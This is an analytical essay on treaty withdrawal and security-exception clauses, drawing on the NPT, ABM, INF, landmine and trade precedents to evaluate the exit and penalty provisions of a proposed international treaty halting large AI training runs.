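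The word "decides" has much the same effect as "considers" in the GATT's security exception, because the state itself judges whether its interests are in jeopardy. The NPT has no tribunal to check even whether the state judged in good faith. Outsiders can more easily judge whether events are "related to the subject matter" of the treaty. A neighbour's secret bomb programme clearly is, unlike a recession, but a government that wants to leave can usually find some connection.

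### What the negotiators added to the test ban

Most of this wording comes from the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev, who negotiated the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union, trace its history in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005). The original British and American draft of the test ban listed specific grounds for withdrawal, such as a violation by another party or a nuclear test by an outside country that endangered the withdrawing state. It also let that state ask for a conference of all the parties to assess the situation.

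The Americans were thinking of China, which was preparing its first test and would probably not join. They also expected some senators to insist on a withdrawal clause. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, held that any country could drop an obligation that became contrary to its supreme interests, and he did not want the text to single out China. The two sides dropped the conference from the text and compromised on the phrase "extraordinary events", which covered a Chinese test without mentioning one.

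American and Soviet negotiators later reused this clause for the NPT and added requirements that a withdrawing state notify the Security Council and give its reasons. Brazil objected that the UN Charter gave the Council no role in how states leave treaties. Romania thought the reasons concerned only the withdrawing state. The Soviet delegate replied that the Council could do its job better if it heard the reasons directly from that state. Both requirements stayed in the treaty.

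*The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) recounts how other governments tried to change the grounds for leaving. Nigeria wanted a right to leave if another country's refusal to join threatened the balance of power in its region. Egypt wanted to tie withdrawal to violations of the treaty or to the supply of nuclear weapons to another state. Neither succeeded. Secretary of State Dean Rusk mentioned the end of NATO and the outbreak of war as possible grounds, which suited West Germany and Italy because both worried about giving up nuclear weapons forever.

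Article X's vague wording made the treaty easier to sign because each government could interpret the clause as covering the threat it feared most. The vagueness also made it hard to argue later that any particular reason for withdrawing was inadequate.

### How North Korea left

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until 1992. IAEA inspectors soon concluded that it had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared, and asked to see other sites nearby. North Korea responded in March 1993 with a notice of withdrawal, citing a joint American and South Korean military exercise called Team Spirit and the inspectors' lack of impartiality.

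Neither reason fits the clause well. Such exercises had taken place many times, and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. Bunn and Timerbaev also doubt that bias among inspectors would relate to the treaty's subject matter. Their reading seems too strict, since inspections are how the treaty works, but a request to visit a site seems unlikely to jeopardise a country's supreme interests.

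China would not support ordering North Korea to stay in the treaty, so the Security Council only called on the country to admit the inspectors, and it refused. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal notice in June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors.

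The agreement broke down in late 2002, after American officials said that North Korea had admitted to enriching uranium. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. It argued that 89 days of its notice period had already passed in 1993, so only one remained. The Security Council took no action. Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal*, attribute this to China, which insisted on negotiations instead.

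The Security Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006. Resolution 1718, which imposed them, also demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal from the treaty.

Governments still disagree about whether North Korea legally left the treaty. In 2005 the G8 countries urged North Korea to "return to full compliance with the NPT", which implies that it was still a member. At NPT conferences, the chair has avoided the question by taking custody of the country's nameplate.

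A halt treaty could easily prevent the one-day trick by requiring a party that suspends its notice to give the full notice again if it later decides to withdraw. But the main problem was that the great powers could not agree on what to do, even though the other parties had 45 months between the announcement and the test.

### Iran's threat to leave

Iran has used the possibility of withdrawal as leverage without withdrawing. Israel and the United States attacked it on 28 February 2026. In a memorandum with the United States that June, Iran reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT and promised not to build nuclear weapons, but the arrangement later collapsed, according to the Russian state television report *В Иране заявили, что не выходили из договора о нераспространении ядерного оружия* (Мамаев, 2026). In September the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, said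 that the decision on leaving would depend on US behavior (Xinhua, *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior*, 2026).

An Iranian member of parliament proposed an urgent bill to leave the NPT. Another member, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, replied that Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, because announcing a withdrawal or even debating it in parliament could harm Iran further. The exchange appears in فيتو's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), an Egyptian news report. Ardestani's argument applies to any treaty with a notice period. A state that announces its exit comes under pressure before it has the forbidden capability, and it may be able to avoid that pressure by cheating quietly instead.

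In late October the chair of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said that the plan to leave the treaty was legally ready, according to the Chinese news report *伊朗议会官员：退出《不扩散核武器条约》计划已准备就绪* (每经网, 2026). On 23 November Iran's foreign ministry said that Iran was still a party and had not decided to leave. Iran would consult Russia and China but could make its own decision, the ministry said, according to the Russian agency Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, 2026). Neither Russia nor China supports an Iranian exit, according to the Izvestia article *Скорого выхода Ирана из ДНЯО ожидать не следует. И вот почему* (Мельникова, 2026).

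The NPT's parties could have agreed on a common approach to withdrawal at their 2026 Review Conference, but 每经网 reported that it ended in May without an agreed outcome document. The previous two conferences, in 2015 and 2022, also ended without one.

### Whether anyone can refuse a withdrawal

At the 2005 Review Conference, the United States called withdrawal a sovereign right. The word "decides" in Article X gives this view some support. Soviet negotiators in the 1960s had gone further, arguing that states could leave any treaty, even one without a withdrawal clause.

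Bunn and Timerbaev think the right to withdraw has limits. Under the law of treaties, a state may leave only as the treaty provides or with the consent of all the other parties. They think negotiators added two requirements to the test ban's wording so that others could judge a state's reasons for leaving. In their view, the Security Council may delay or prevent a withdrawal that threatens the peace. Bunn and Rhinelander add that each party consented to such action by accepting the clause.

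Nielsen and Simpson take a middle position, concluding that the Council can review and judge the reasons for a withdrawal but cannot veto it. They rely partly on the treaty's historian Mohamed Shaker, who described the added requirements as a brake on hasty exits that left the basic right to withdraw intact.

This middle position fits the text best. Article X requires the leaving state to give the Council its reasons but does not empower the Council to reject them. The Council's power comes from the UN Charter, which lets it act against a threat to the peace from any country, including one that never joined the NPT. The added requirements still help in practice by giving the Council three months' warning and a document to examine.

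That warning would be of little use in the most important cases under a halt. The United States and China can each veto Security Council action, so either could leave the treaty and then block any response.

### American withdrawals from treaties with Russia

The United States left two arms control treaties with Russia under similar clauses, and no outside body ruled on its reasons in either case.

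The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, citing the danger that terrorists and hostile states would acquire such missiles. This danger had grown over many years, so it did not fit the phrase "extraordinary events" well. Bunn and Timerbaev suggest that a new treaty with Russia in 2002 was probably one of the concessions the United States made for leaving. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an agreement to ban land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The day after that, workers broke ground in Alaska on silos for American interceptors.

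In February 2019 the United States gave notice that it would leave the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It had a stronger reason this time, because it and its NATO allies regarded a Russian missile as a violation. It left on 2 August and, 16 days later, tested a missile of a type the treaty had banned. As Scher and colleagues note, Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty either.

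The speed of that test suggests that a notice period can do little to delay a state that prepares during it. The defence ministry of a state leaving a halt could use the notice period to assemble training data, write code and build a larger data centre, then start training as soon as the treaty stopped applying.

### The landmine convention's rule for wartime

Under Article 20 of the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines, a state that wants to withdraw must give six months' notice and a full explanation. If the state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, the withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over. This keeps the ban in force when armies most want to use mines.

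Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal in 2025, citing the threat from Russia, which has never joined the treaty. They were at peace, so their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

Ukraine was already at war and could not leave this way. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the convention instead, and several parties objected that the convention does not allow suspension. The wartime rule therefore kept Ukraine in the treaty on paper but did not ensure that it complied.

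The five other countries already had enough reason to leave, but Article 20 gave them another, because they might have been unable to leave after a war began. A halt treaty that forbade withdrawal during a crisis would similarly tempt a nervous government to give notice at the first sign of tension, when diplomacy might still work.

| Treaty | Notice | Statement of reasons | Further condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
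| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 3 months | No | None |
| NPT, 1968 | 3 months | Yes | None |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | Yes | None |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 6 months | Yes | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 90 days | Yes | None |
| Landmine convention, 1997 | 6 months | Yes | No exit during armed conflict |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | 12 months | No | Removal or disabling of AI chips |

### Proposals to make leaving harder

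North Korea's exit led several governments to propose restrictions on withdrawal. In 2004 Germany suggested that a state in breach of the NPT should not be able to withdraw, and that nuclear equipment and know-how acquired through membership should remain under inspection forever. France wanted a withdrawing state to return what it had received. In 2005 the European Union proposed freezing such equipment before dismantling or returning it. The United States called withdrawal a sovereign right but wanted the Security Council to meet promptly after any notice of withdrawal.

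Pierre Goldschmidt, who had run the IAEA's inspections, wanted the Security Council to adopt a general resolution on withdrawal in advance. If the IAEA found a state in breach and the state then gave notice that it was leaving the treaty, the resolution would treat the withdrawal as a threat to the peace and require the state's nuclear material and facilities to remain under inspection. The Council would not have to negotiate these consequences during a crisis, when a particular country's friends and enemies were already taking sides.

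In September 2009, the Council adopted a small part of this agenda in Resolution 1887. It promised to address any notice of withdrawal without delay and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed as a member, but made no penalty automatic.

The stronger proposals stalled partly because Review Conferences decide by consensus. Many states without nuclear weapons saw new limits on withdrawal as another burden, while the five nuclear-weapon states had yet to disarm. The option to leave also gave the states without nuclear weapons some leverage. The Security Council's permanent members had little reason to commit to punishing a country that might turn out to be an ally. Goldschmidt's plan depended on governments making that commitment before they knew which country would be the first to leave.

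A duty to return equipment would have covered only part of North Korea's programme. Bunn and Rhinelander explain that the country's main reactor was copied from a published British design and probably ran largely on domestic uranium. The rule would have more effect on AI, because most countries rely on imported chips. But it would have little effect on the United States, since American companies design most of these chips. China makes some of its own chips, which the rule would not cover.

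### The exit terms in the MIRI draft

Article XV of the MIRI draft allows a state to leave if it decides, as under the NPT, that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During the twelve-month notice period, it must help the technical body and the council's members certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also hand over or permanently disable every cluster above the limit of 16 H100s, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment. Even after it leaves, other parties may take Protective Actions against it, including military strikes, if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

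Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the duties during the notice period go beyond what they readily found in existing treaties. The duties are meant to reduce the need for force, since the other parties would have less to fear from a former member without AI chips. Oddly, their clause omits both requirements that the NPT added to the test ban's withdrawal clause. The leaving state notifies only the technical body and does not have to give its reasons. A drafter should restore the statement of reasons, which would help the other parties distinguish a state that had discovered cheating from one that wanted a head start.

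A major power leaving out of fear would be unlikely to comply with the rule on chips. Suppose the United States has strong evidence of a secret Chinese training run, and China vetoes action by the council. If the United States gives notice, Article XV requires it to disable its own chips within a year, under Chinese oversight, while the secret run continues. It would also lose the AI services that its companies and armed forces use every day. The 700,000 H100-equivalents at one Amazon site would be worth about $22 billion at the draft's 2025 chip price. The United States would more likely leave without complying, or stay and train in secret.

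The clause is more realistic for a small country that depends on imported chips and could not resist joint pressure from the United States and China.

The threat of force after withdrawal also has legal limits. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea after it had announced its exit. But the Security Council adopted that resolution under the UN Charter, after a nuclear test, and did not authorise military strikes. The Charter permits force only in self-defence or with the Council's approval, and a halt treaty could not widen these grounds because the Charter prevails over other treaties. Lawyers would disagree about whether a large training run counts as an armed attack that justifies self-defence.

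Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could each install switches in the other's clusters that could permanently shut down the chips. New chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. The parties could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. None of these methods would need the leaving state's cooperation, but the first two would let a rival disable a country's AI systems during a war. A host country would be less threatening, though it might give in to whichever power pressed it harder.

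### Whether a year's notice is long enough

Under a halt, the notice period could be much longer than the time a state needs for a breakout, whereas the NPT's was much shorter than the time North Korea needed to test a bomb. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, 100,000 H100s could match Grok 4's training run in about two months, and that of a 2026 frontier model of the size Nesov estimates in about five. A state that started training the day it gave notice could finish the larger run about seven months before the notice period ended.

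A year's notice is therefore useful only if inspectors can prevent training during that year. The draft requires the chips to be gone or disabled by the end of the period but sets no earlier deadline. It would be safer for inspectors to slow the links between chips within days of the notice, as they would at a classified data centre, though the chips could still run existing models. A frightened government would find this easier to accept than destroying the chips, because it could restore the links after leaving the treaty. But it could then start a large training run within days or weeks, so the other parties would gain little more than a year's warning.

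A long notice period might also end the whole halt. If China gave notice, the United States would not want to stay bound after China was free, and might give notice the same week. Each government would then spend the year preparing to train, even if the first notice had been a bargaining move. The treaty could reduce this danger by allowing a conditional notice, which lapses if the first state cancels its own.

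A withdrawal clause along these lines might say:

1. A party gives all other parties and the standing panel twelve months' notice, with its reasons and supporting evidence.
2. Within 72 hours, inspectors slow the links at the party's declared data centres. All inspections and training limits continue until the notice period ends.
3. Within 30 days, the panel reports on whether the events in the notice occurred. It cannot block the withdrawal.
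4. The party may cancel its notice at any time. A later notice starts a new twelve-month period.
5. Another party may give notice on the condition that the first one leaves. Its notice lapses if the first party cancels.

The panel's report would not keep a determined government in the treaty. But if the panel confirmed that a rival had cheated, the other parties could focus on stopping the cheating, which might persuade the withdrawing state to stay. If the panel found no evidence of cheating, the other parties would have early warning that the state might simply want to train AI.

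The second paragraph is the most likely to fail. A government that expected a rival to break out might refuse to let inspectors touch its links, and the others would have to treat the refusal as a sign that training was about to begin.

### How the exit affects the exception

Helfer describes withdrawal clauses as a kind of insurance that makes governments more willing to accept demanding treaties. A government that knows it can leave a failing halt has less need for a security exception that covers every possible disaster. If leaving means giving up its AI chips and risking military strikes, it will probably demand a broad, self-judging exception. If drafters added an exception to the MIRI draft without softening Article XV, both Washington and Beijing would probably make this demand.

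An exit that is too easy would also let a government threaten to leave unless the panel approved its emergency training run. The panel's members would then have to weigh one dangerous run against the collapse of the halt. North Korea's 1993 notice helped bring the United States into negotiations, and another government might expect the same tactic to work on a panel. The one-year notice period would weaken the threat, because a government that urgently wanted to train would still have to wait a year.

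Negotiators could also limit the treaty's duration. West Germany and Italy did not want to renounce nuclear weapons indefinitely, so the NPT initially ran for 25 years, and its parties made it permanent in 1995. A five- or ten-year halt would give governments less reason to leave early and might make them less insistent on a wide exception. But it would also give every party a date by which to prepare to resume training. The MIRI draft avoids this by setting no end date, and it provides for a review conference every three years.

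Withdrawal is too slow for an emergency like the intrusion into the power grid. It makes more sense when the halt is failing, either because a rival is cheating and nobody can stop it or because a country outside the treaty is getting close to superintelligence. The British and American negotiators of the test ban listed very similar grounds before they settled for "extraordinary events". A halt treaty could name these two grounds, which would give the panel specific claims to check.

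## Attaching a cost to invoking the exception

A panel can judge an emergency training run only if rival states agree on its members and the ministry running it shows the panel some evidence. A treaty could avoid both problems by letting a government invoke the exception whenever it likes but requiring it to give something up each time. Nobody would have to decide whether the government was sincere. If the sacrifice were set at the right level, governments would invoke the exception only when they badly needed it.

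### How high the price should be

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modeled the effect of such a cost in a trade agreement. In their model, two countries trade year after year, and both do well if both keep their trade barriers low. In any single year, each would do better by raising its own barriers while the other kept to the deal, but if both raise them, both lose.

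The temptation to break the deal varies. A surge of imports or a close election can give an industry more influence over its government, and neither government knows how strong that pressure will be in future years. Without an escape clause, one breach ends cooperation for good. The deal then survives only if, even in the worst year,

B ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (P − N)

Here B is what a government gains by breaking the deal that year, P is the average yearly value of cooperation, N is the yearly value of a trade war, and δ is the weight the government gives to next year compared with this one. If cooperation is worth 10 more per year than a trade war and δ is 0.9, the deal's future is worth 90. A government that could gain 150 from a breach would end the deal.

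An escape clause gives the government a third choice. It can raise its barriers for a year, pay a penalty and then go back to cooperating, and the other country does not retaliate. The table shows what a government would do at three penalty levels if the future value of the deal stays at 90.

| Penalty | Ordinary year (gain 5) | Bad year (gain 40) | Exceptional year (gain 150) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
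| 3 | Invokes | Invokes | Invokes |
| 30 | Complies | Invokes | Invokes |
| 120 | Complies | Complies | Leaves |

At a penalty of 3, the agreement lasts but achieves nothing. At 120, it works well until the first exceptional year, when the government would rather lose 90 by leaving than pay 120 to stay. (In the full model the 90 also changes with the penalty, because frequent escapes make the agreement less valuable.)

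Rosendorff and Milner show that two identical countries would agree on a moderate penalty. Countries that differ would find it harder to agree, because one that can withstand domestic pressure would want a higher penalty than one that often gives in. They also argue that an escape clause makes an agreement easier to sign, because no government has to fear being stuck with a bad bargain.

The model also needs no judge, because the country pays openly and the institution only confirms the payment. This is attractive for a halt led by two powers that would both resist a court.

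### What happened when trade partners charged

Article XIX of the GATT lets a country restrict imports that seriously injure one of its industries. Under the original rules, the country had to offer compensation, usually lower tariffs on other goods, or accept equivalent restrictions on its own exports. Governments used this safeguard only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, according to Rosendorff and Milner. They used antidumping duties, which target unfairly cheap imports and require no compensation, more than 2,000 times from 1970 onward. The contrast fits the theory that requiring compensation discourages use, though Article XIX also required stronger proof of injury.

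Governments found other easy ways around Article XIX, such as pressing foreign exporters to limit their sales "voluntarily". In the 1990s, negotiators banned those arrangements and made Article XIX less burdensome to use by delaying retaliation for three years in many cases. A halt would have a similar loophole if getting a permit for a "safety evaluation" were less burdensome for a ministry than invoking the exception.

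Compensation became rare as tariffs fell and governments had less left to offer. Lester and Zhu (2019), in *A Proposal for “Rebalancing” to Deal with “National Security” Trade Restrictions*, cite a count of ten compensation agreements or offers in the 1950s, eight in the 1960s and only two from 1970 to 1987.

The GATT sets no penalty for invoking its security exception, but America's trading partners imposed one in 2018, after the United States put tariffs on an estimated $44.9 billion of steel and aluminium imports. Canada responded with tariffs on about $12 billion of American goods, Mexico on $3.7 billion, the European Union on $2.9 billion and China on $2.5 billion. They did not wait for a ruling on whether the American tariffs were lawful, arguing that the tariffs were really safeguards, which would have allowed immediate retaliation. Lester and Zhu saw little legal basis for this, and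 in 2023 WTO panels rejected the argument when China and Turkey made it.

The retaliation helped bring about a settlement in May 2019, when the United States exempted Canada and Mexico and both dropped their own tariffs. The Trump administration also had another reason to settle, because it needed support in Congress for a new North American trade agreement. The earlier retaliation did not deter Trump from ending the exemptions and imposing the tariffs again in March 2025.

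Lester and Zhu want to formalize such consequences through what they call rebalancing. A government that restricted trade for security reasons would announce the restriction immediately and name three products or services on which it might lower barriers in return. If negotiations failed, its trading partners could retaliate by an equivalent amount. They would have to wait six months to a year if the government had given notice, but could act immediately if it had not. A standing committee would discuss each case.

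The proposal avoids years of litigation over a country's motives, which a court may never establish. But it places the same burden on a country under real attack as on one that is protecting its steel industry.

### Notice and time limits in human rights treaties

Human rights treaties rely on disclosure instead of compensation. Under Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a government may suspend, or "derogate" from, some rights during an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation. It must suspend no more than the situation strictly requires, and it must tell the UN which rights it has suspended, why, and when the suspension ends. It may never suspend certain core rights, including freedom from torture and slavery.

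In *Emergency and Escape* (2011), Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss studied who uses this option. They found 586 derogations by 33 states from the covenant and the European and American human rights conventions. They then used US State Department reports and other sources to identify emergencies, whether or not a government had declared them. Between 1977 and 2007, states that belonged to one of the treaties faced emergencies in 1,193 cases, counting each state once per year. Governments derogated in about a fifth of these cases.

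A statistical comparison found that stable democracies were more likely to derogate, as were countries whose courts can review the government's actions. The comparison controlled for political violence, population, income and the time since a state's last derogation. Aid from and trade with the United States and Europe made no measurable difference. Hafner-Burton and colleagues conclude that governments derogate mainly to reassure their own voters and judges, who can later check whether the government kept to the rights and dates in its notice.

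The study is a limited guide for a halt treaty. Its data show whether courts have the power of review but not whether they use it. The study also explains who files a notice, without establishing whether filing one reduces abuse.

Time limits had mixed results. Peru's constitution caps a state of emergency at 60 days but allows renewal, and Peru filed 264 of the 586 derogations. When the study appeared, Israel had kept a derogation in force since 1991. Governments that had derogated recently were more likely to do so again.

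The COVID-19 pandemic showed that governments may all invoke an exception at once. The International Law Association (ILA, 2020) counted 36 derogations related to the pandemic by 5 May 2020, a number it called unprecedented. *Pandemic Pass*, a study of these derogations, lists 18 by Guatemala and 17 by Peru under the ICCPR, and finds that the overall pattern does not fit the earlier result about democracies. The appeal to voters and judges may therefore matter less in a sudden crisis that everyone can see.

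### What a halt could charge

A halt treaty could copy the idea of core duties that apply even in an emergency. Invoking the exception would raise the FLOP limit for one training run to a fixed ceiling and change nothing else. Inspectors would keep their access, and the ban on passing exempt models to companies or allies would still apply.

Public notice, perhaps ten days before training starts, would discourage flimsy excuses. The defence ministry would have to describe the intrusion into its power grid, and other governments could compare the description with their own intelligence. But the notice would also reveal to the intruders that the ministry was struggling, and show rivals which building to watch or attack. Confidential notice to the other parties would avoid alerting the intruders, but it would leave voters unable to object. Public notice would also constrain Washington more than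 Beijing, because Congress and American courts can challenge a president in ways that no Chinese institution can challenge the Communist Party.

Expiry would stop a government from turning one emergency into a permanent programme, but not from training the first model. To prevent renewals like Peru's, the treaty could make a government wait two years before invoking the exception again. That rule would fail if the emergency outlasted the wait or a worse one followed, since a government with no lawful way to train might train anyway.

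A penalty paid in chips may be cheap. Suppose the ministry had to surrender two chips for every one it used in the run. If it used 2,000 H100s, it would surrender 4,000 chips, worth $125 million at the MIRI draft's 2025 price, or a little more than an F-35 fighter. That might deter a small country, but a great power would readily pay it.

A ban on new chips would be a heavier penalty. The draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It* would deny AI chips to countries outside it, and a milder version could stop deliveries for a year to a state that invokes the exception. Like a duty to return equipment on withdrawal, this would work mainly against countries that import their chips, and it might push China to build up its own chip industry.

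The treaty could also suspend an invoking state's vote, which would at least stop the state from voting to weaken supervision of its own training run. But in the MIRI draft's two-member council, neither power would accept a general suspension, because only its rival could then vote. Russia's experience in the Council of Europe suggests that a determined state can also wait out the penalty. The organisation's parliamentary assembly suspended Russian delegates' votes in 2014 over the annexation of Crimea. Russia stopped paying its dues in 2017, and the assembly restored the votes in 2019, although Russia still held Crimea.

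Extra inspection is the most useful burden to attach to the exception, because it makes the exempt run less dangerous as well as more burdensome. The MIRI draft already lets its council order additional monitoring after a violation. A treaty could require the same monitoring of any state that invoked the exception, for two years and at all its large data centres. A ministry planning to hide a bigger programme behind a small exempt run would then have good reason not to invoke the exception. It might decide to cheat instead, and so might an honest ministry that feared inspection would expose its secrets.

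Whatever the penalty for invoking the exception, a country should bear it before training begins. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a country accepts the penalty because it wants to keep cooperating afterwards. A government with a powerful new AI model may no longer care about cooperating. Inspectors could seal the surrendered chips, or move them to a third country, before allowing the run to start.

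### How one invocation could end the halt

The closest equivalent to trade retaliation would be a matching right. If one state trained a model above the limit, the others could each train one of the same size. This should deter a government that wants a lead, since its rivals would soon catch up. It would also reassure those rivals, who might otherwise leave the treaty.

Letting a rival match each exempted run could destroy the halt as easily as preserve it. Suppose the United States invokes the exception for a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP and China matches it. Two forbidden models now exist instead of one, and neither government knows how good the other's is. Each can call the other's model a new emergency and invoke the exception again. If every run is twice the size of the one before, the ninth takes 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the largest known training run of 2025. With 100,000 H100s each,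 the two countries could take turns and complete all nine in about six months of computing.

Trade negotiators dealt with a milder version of this problem. Under a 1942 agreement between the United States and Mexico, a country hurt by the other's safeguard could terminate the whole agreement. The GATT limited the response to suspending "substantially equivalent" concessions. A halt treaty could likewise allow each party one training run to match the size of the other's, and specify that a matching run does not justify invoking the exception again. This would prevent each invocation from legally justifying the next, but both governments would still fear each other's models.

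Lester and Zhu prefer compensation to retaliation because it lowers trade barriers instead of raising them. Their reasoning applies even more strongly to a treaty to halt AI training. A state that invokes the exception and compensates by sealing some of its chips reduces the amount of training it can do, while a rival that retaliates by training a matching model increases the danger for everyone, including itself. But the rival would have to accept the sealed chips as fair compensation, and it might not if it thought the exempt model was worth far more.

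### When the gain is too large for any price

Now suppose a government believes that a single run has a 5 per cent chance of giving it a decisive military advantage, which it values at 10,000 on the scale used above. The expected gain is 500, and the future of the treaty is still worth 90, so the government trains the model whatever the penalty. If the penalty is below 90, it invokes the exception and accepts the penalty, and if the penalty is higher, it leaves the treaty.

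To keep the government from training, the treaty would need a penalty above 500 for invoking the exception, plus another above 410 that still applied if the government left the treaty. Few ordinary sanctions would be that severe, and a government whose gamble succeeded could refuse to accept the penalties.

A government that expects its rival to win such an advantage is even harder to restrain. It doesn't expect the halt to last, so staying in is worth almost nothing to it, and it would leave rather than accept even a modest penalty.

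Rosendorff and Milner note that arms control agreements such as the ABM and INF treaties let states withdraw but not temporarily suspend their obligations. They suggest this is because leaders face less unpredictable domestic pressure over weapons than over trade. The lasting effects of a suspension probably matter too, since a country's rivals may never recover from a year in which it could build whatever it wanted.

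Scher and colleagues would dispute the figure of 10,000, because they think everybody loses a race to superintelligence and so a government would gain nothing by cheating. A government that agreed would not need a penalty to deter it. But it might still believe that its own training run was large enough to beat a rival and too small to be catastrophic, and nobody can reliably predict whether it would be right.

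### Force as the remaining penalty

Supporters of a halt can reply that a state invoking the exception would face far worse consequences than the treaty's own charges. Announcing a large training run would alarm every other power, and some might use force to stop it. These consequences would also meet the requirement in the calculation above, because they would still apply if the state left the treaty.

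*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out a version of this argument called "mutual assured AI malfunction". The argument is that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, and would therefore sabotage or even bomb American data centres to prevent it.

Article XII of the MIRI draft turns this threat into a treaty rule by setting conditions for Protective Actions, such as sabotage and strikes on data centres. A party may act only if it has credible evidence that someone is trying, or is about to try, to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty. Its actions must be necessary and proportionate, and should come after sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, unless time is short. It must publicly state its targets and its conditions for stopping,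 and it may not annex territory or try to change the government. Other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the attack afterwards.

Scher and colleagues argue that states would act in self-defence whatever a treaty said. Writing the rules down makes the threat clearer to anyone tempted to cheat and lets the treaty limit abuse.

The obvious objection is that the article invites preventive war, because each government decides for itself whether its evidence is credible and may attack before any training has started. The requirement to try peaceful measures first does not apply in an emergency, and a government that fears a fast training run will always see one. If the United States or China attacked, it could veto a finding that it had acted wrongly. In effect, the draft has a self-judging exception for the use of force, though it has none for training. *Article XII* of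 the companion treaty has nearly the same wording, but its larger council decides by vote and reports to a conference of all parties, so a finding against the attacker is at least possible.

A security exception would also narrow what Article XII permits. The article covers only activities "in violation of" the treaty, and a training run under a valid exception would not violate it. Invoking the exception would therefore remove the other parties' permission under the treaty to attack. The drafters could extend the article to cover exempted runs, but few governments would invoke an exception that gave their rivals permission to attack them.

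The historical evidence is mixed on whether states would carry out the threat. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s to stop it from getting the bomb. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked Iran again in February 2026, so the first strikes evidently had not resolved the dispute. Unlike Iran, the United States and China could respond with nuclear weapons, and a promise not to retaliate would be hard to believe after a missile had hit a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia. Sabotage by hackers seems more likely, since the attacker could deny it and the victim could choose not to escalate.

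The threat of force also discourages ministries from giving the required notice. A ministry with a very large data centre loses little by announcing a training run, because its rivals probably know about the site already, but a ministry with a secret cluster of 2,000 chips would be safer if it said nothing.
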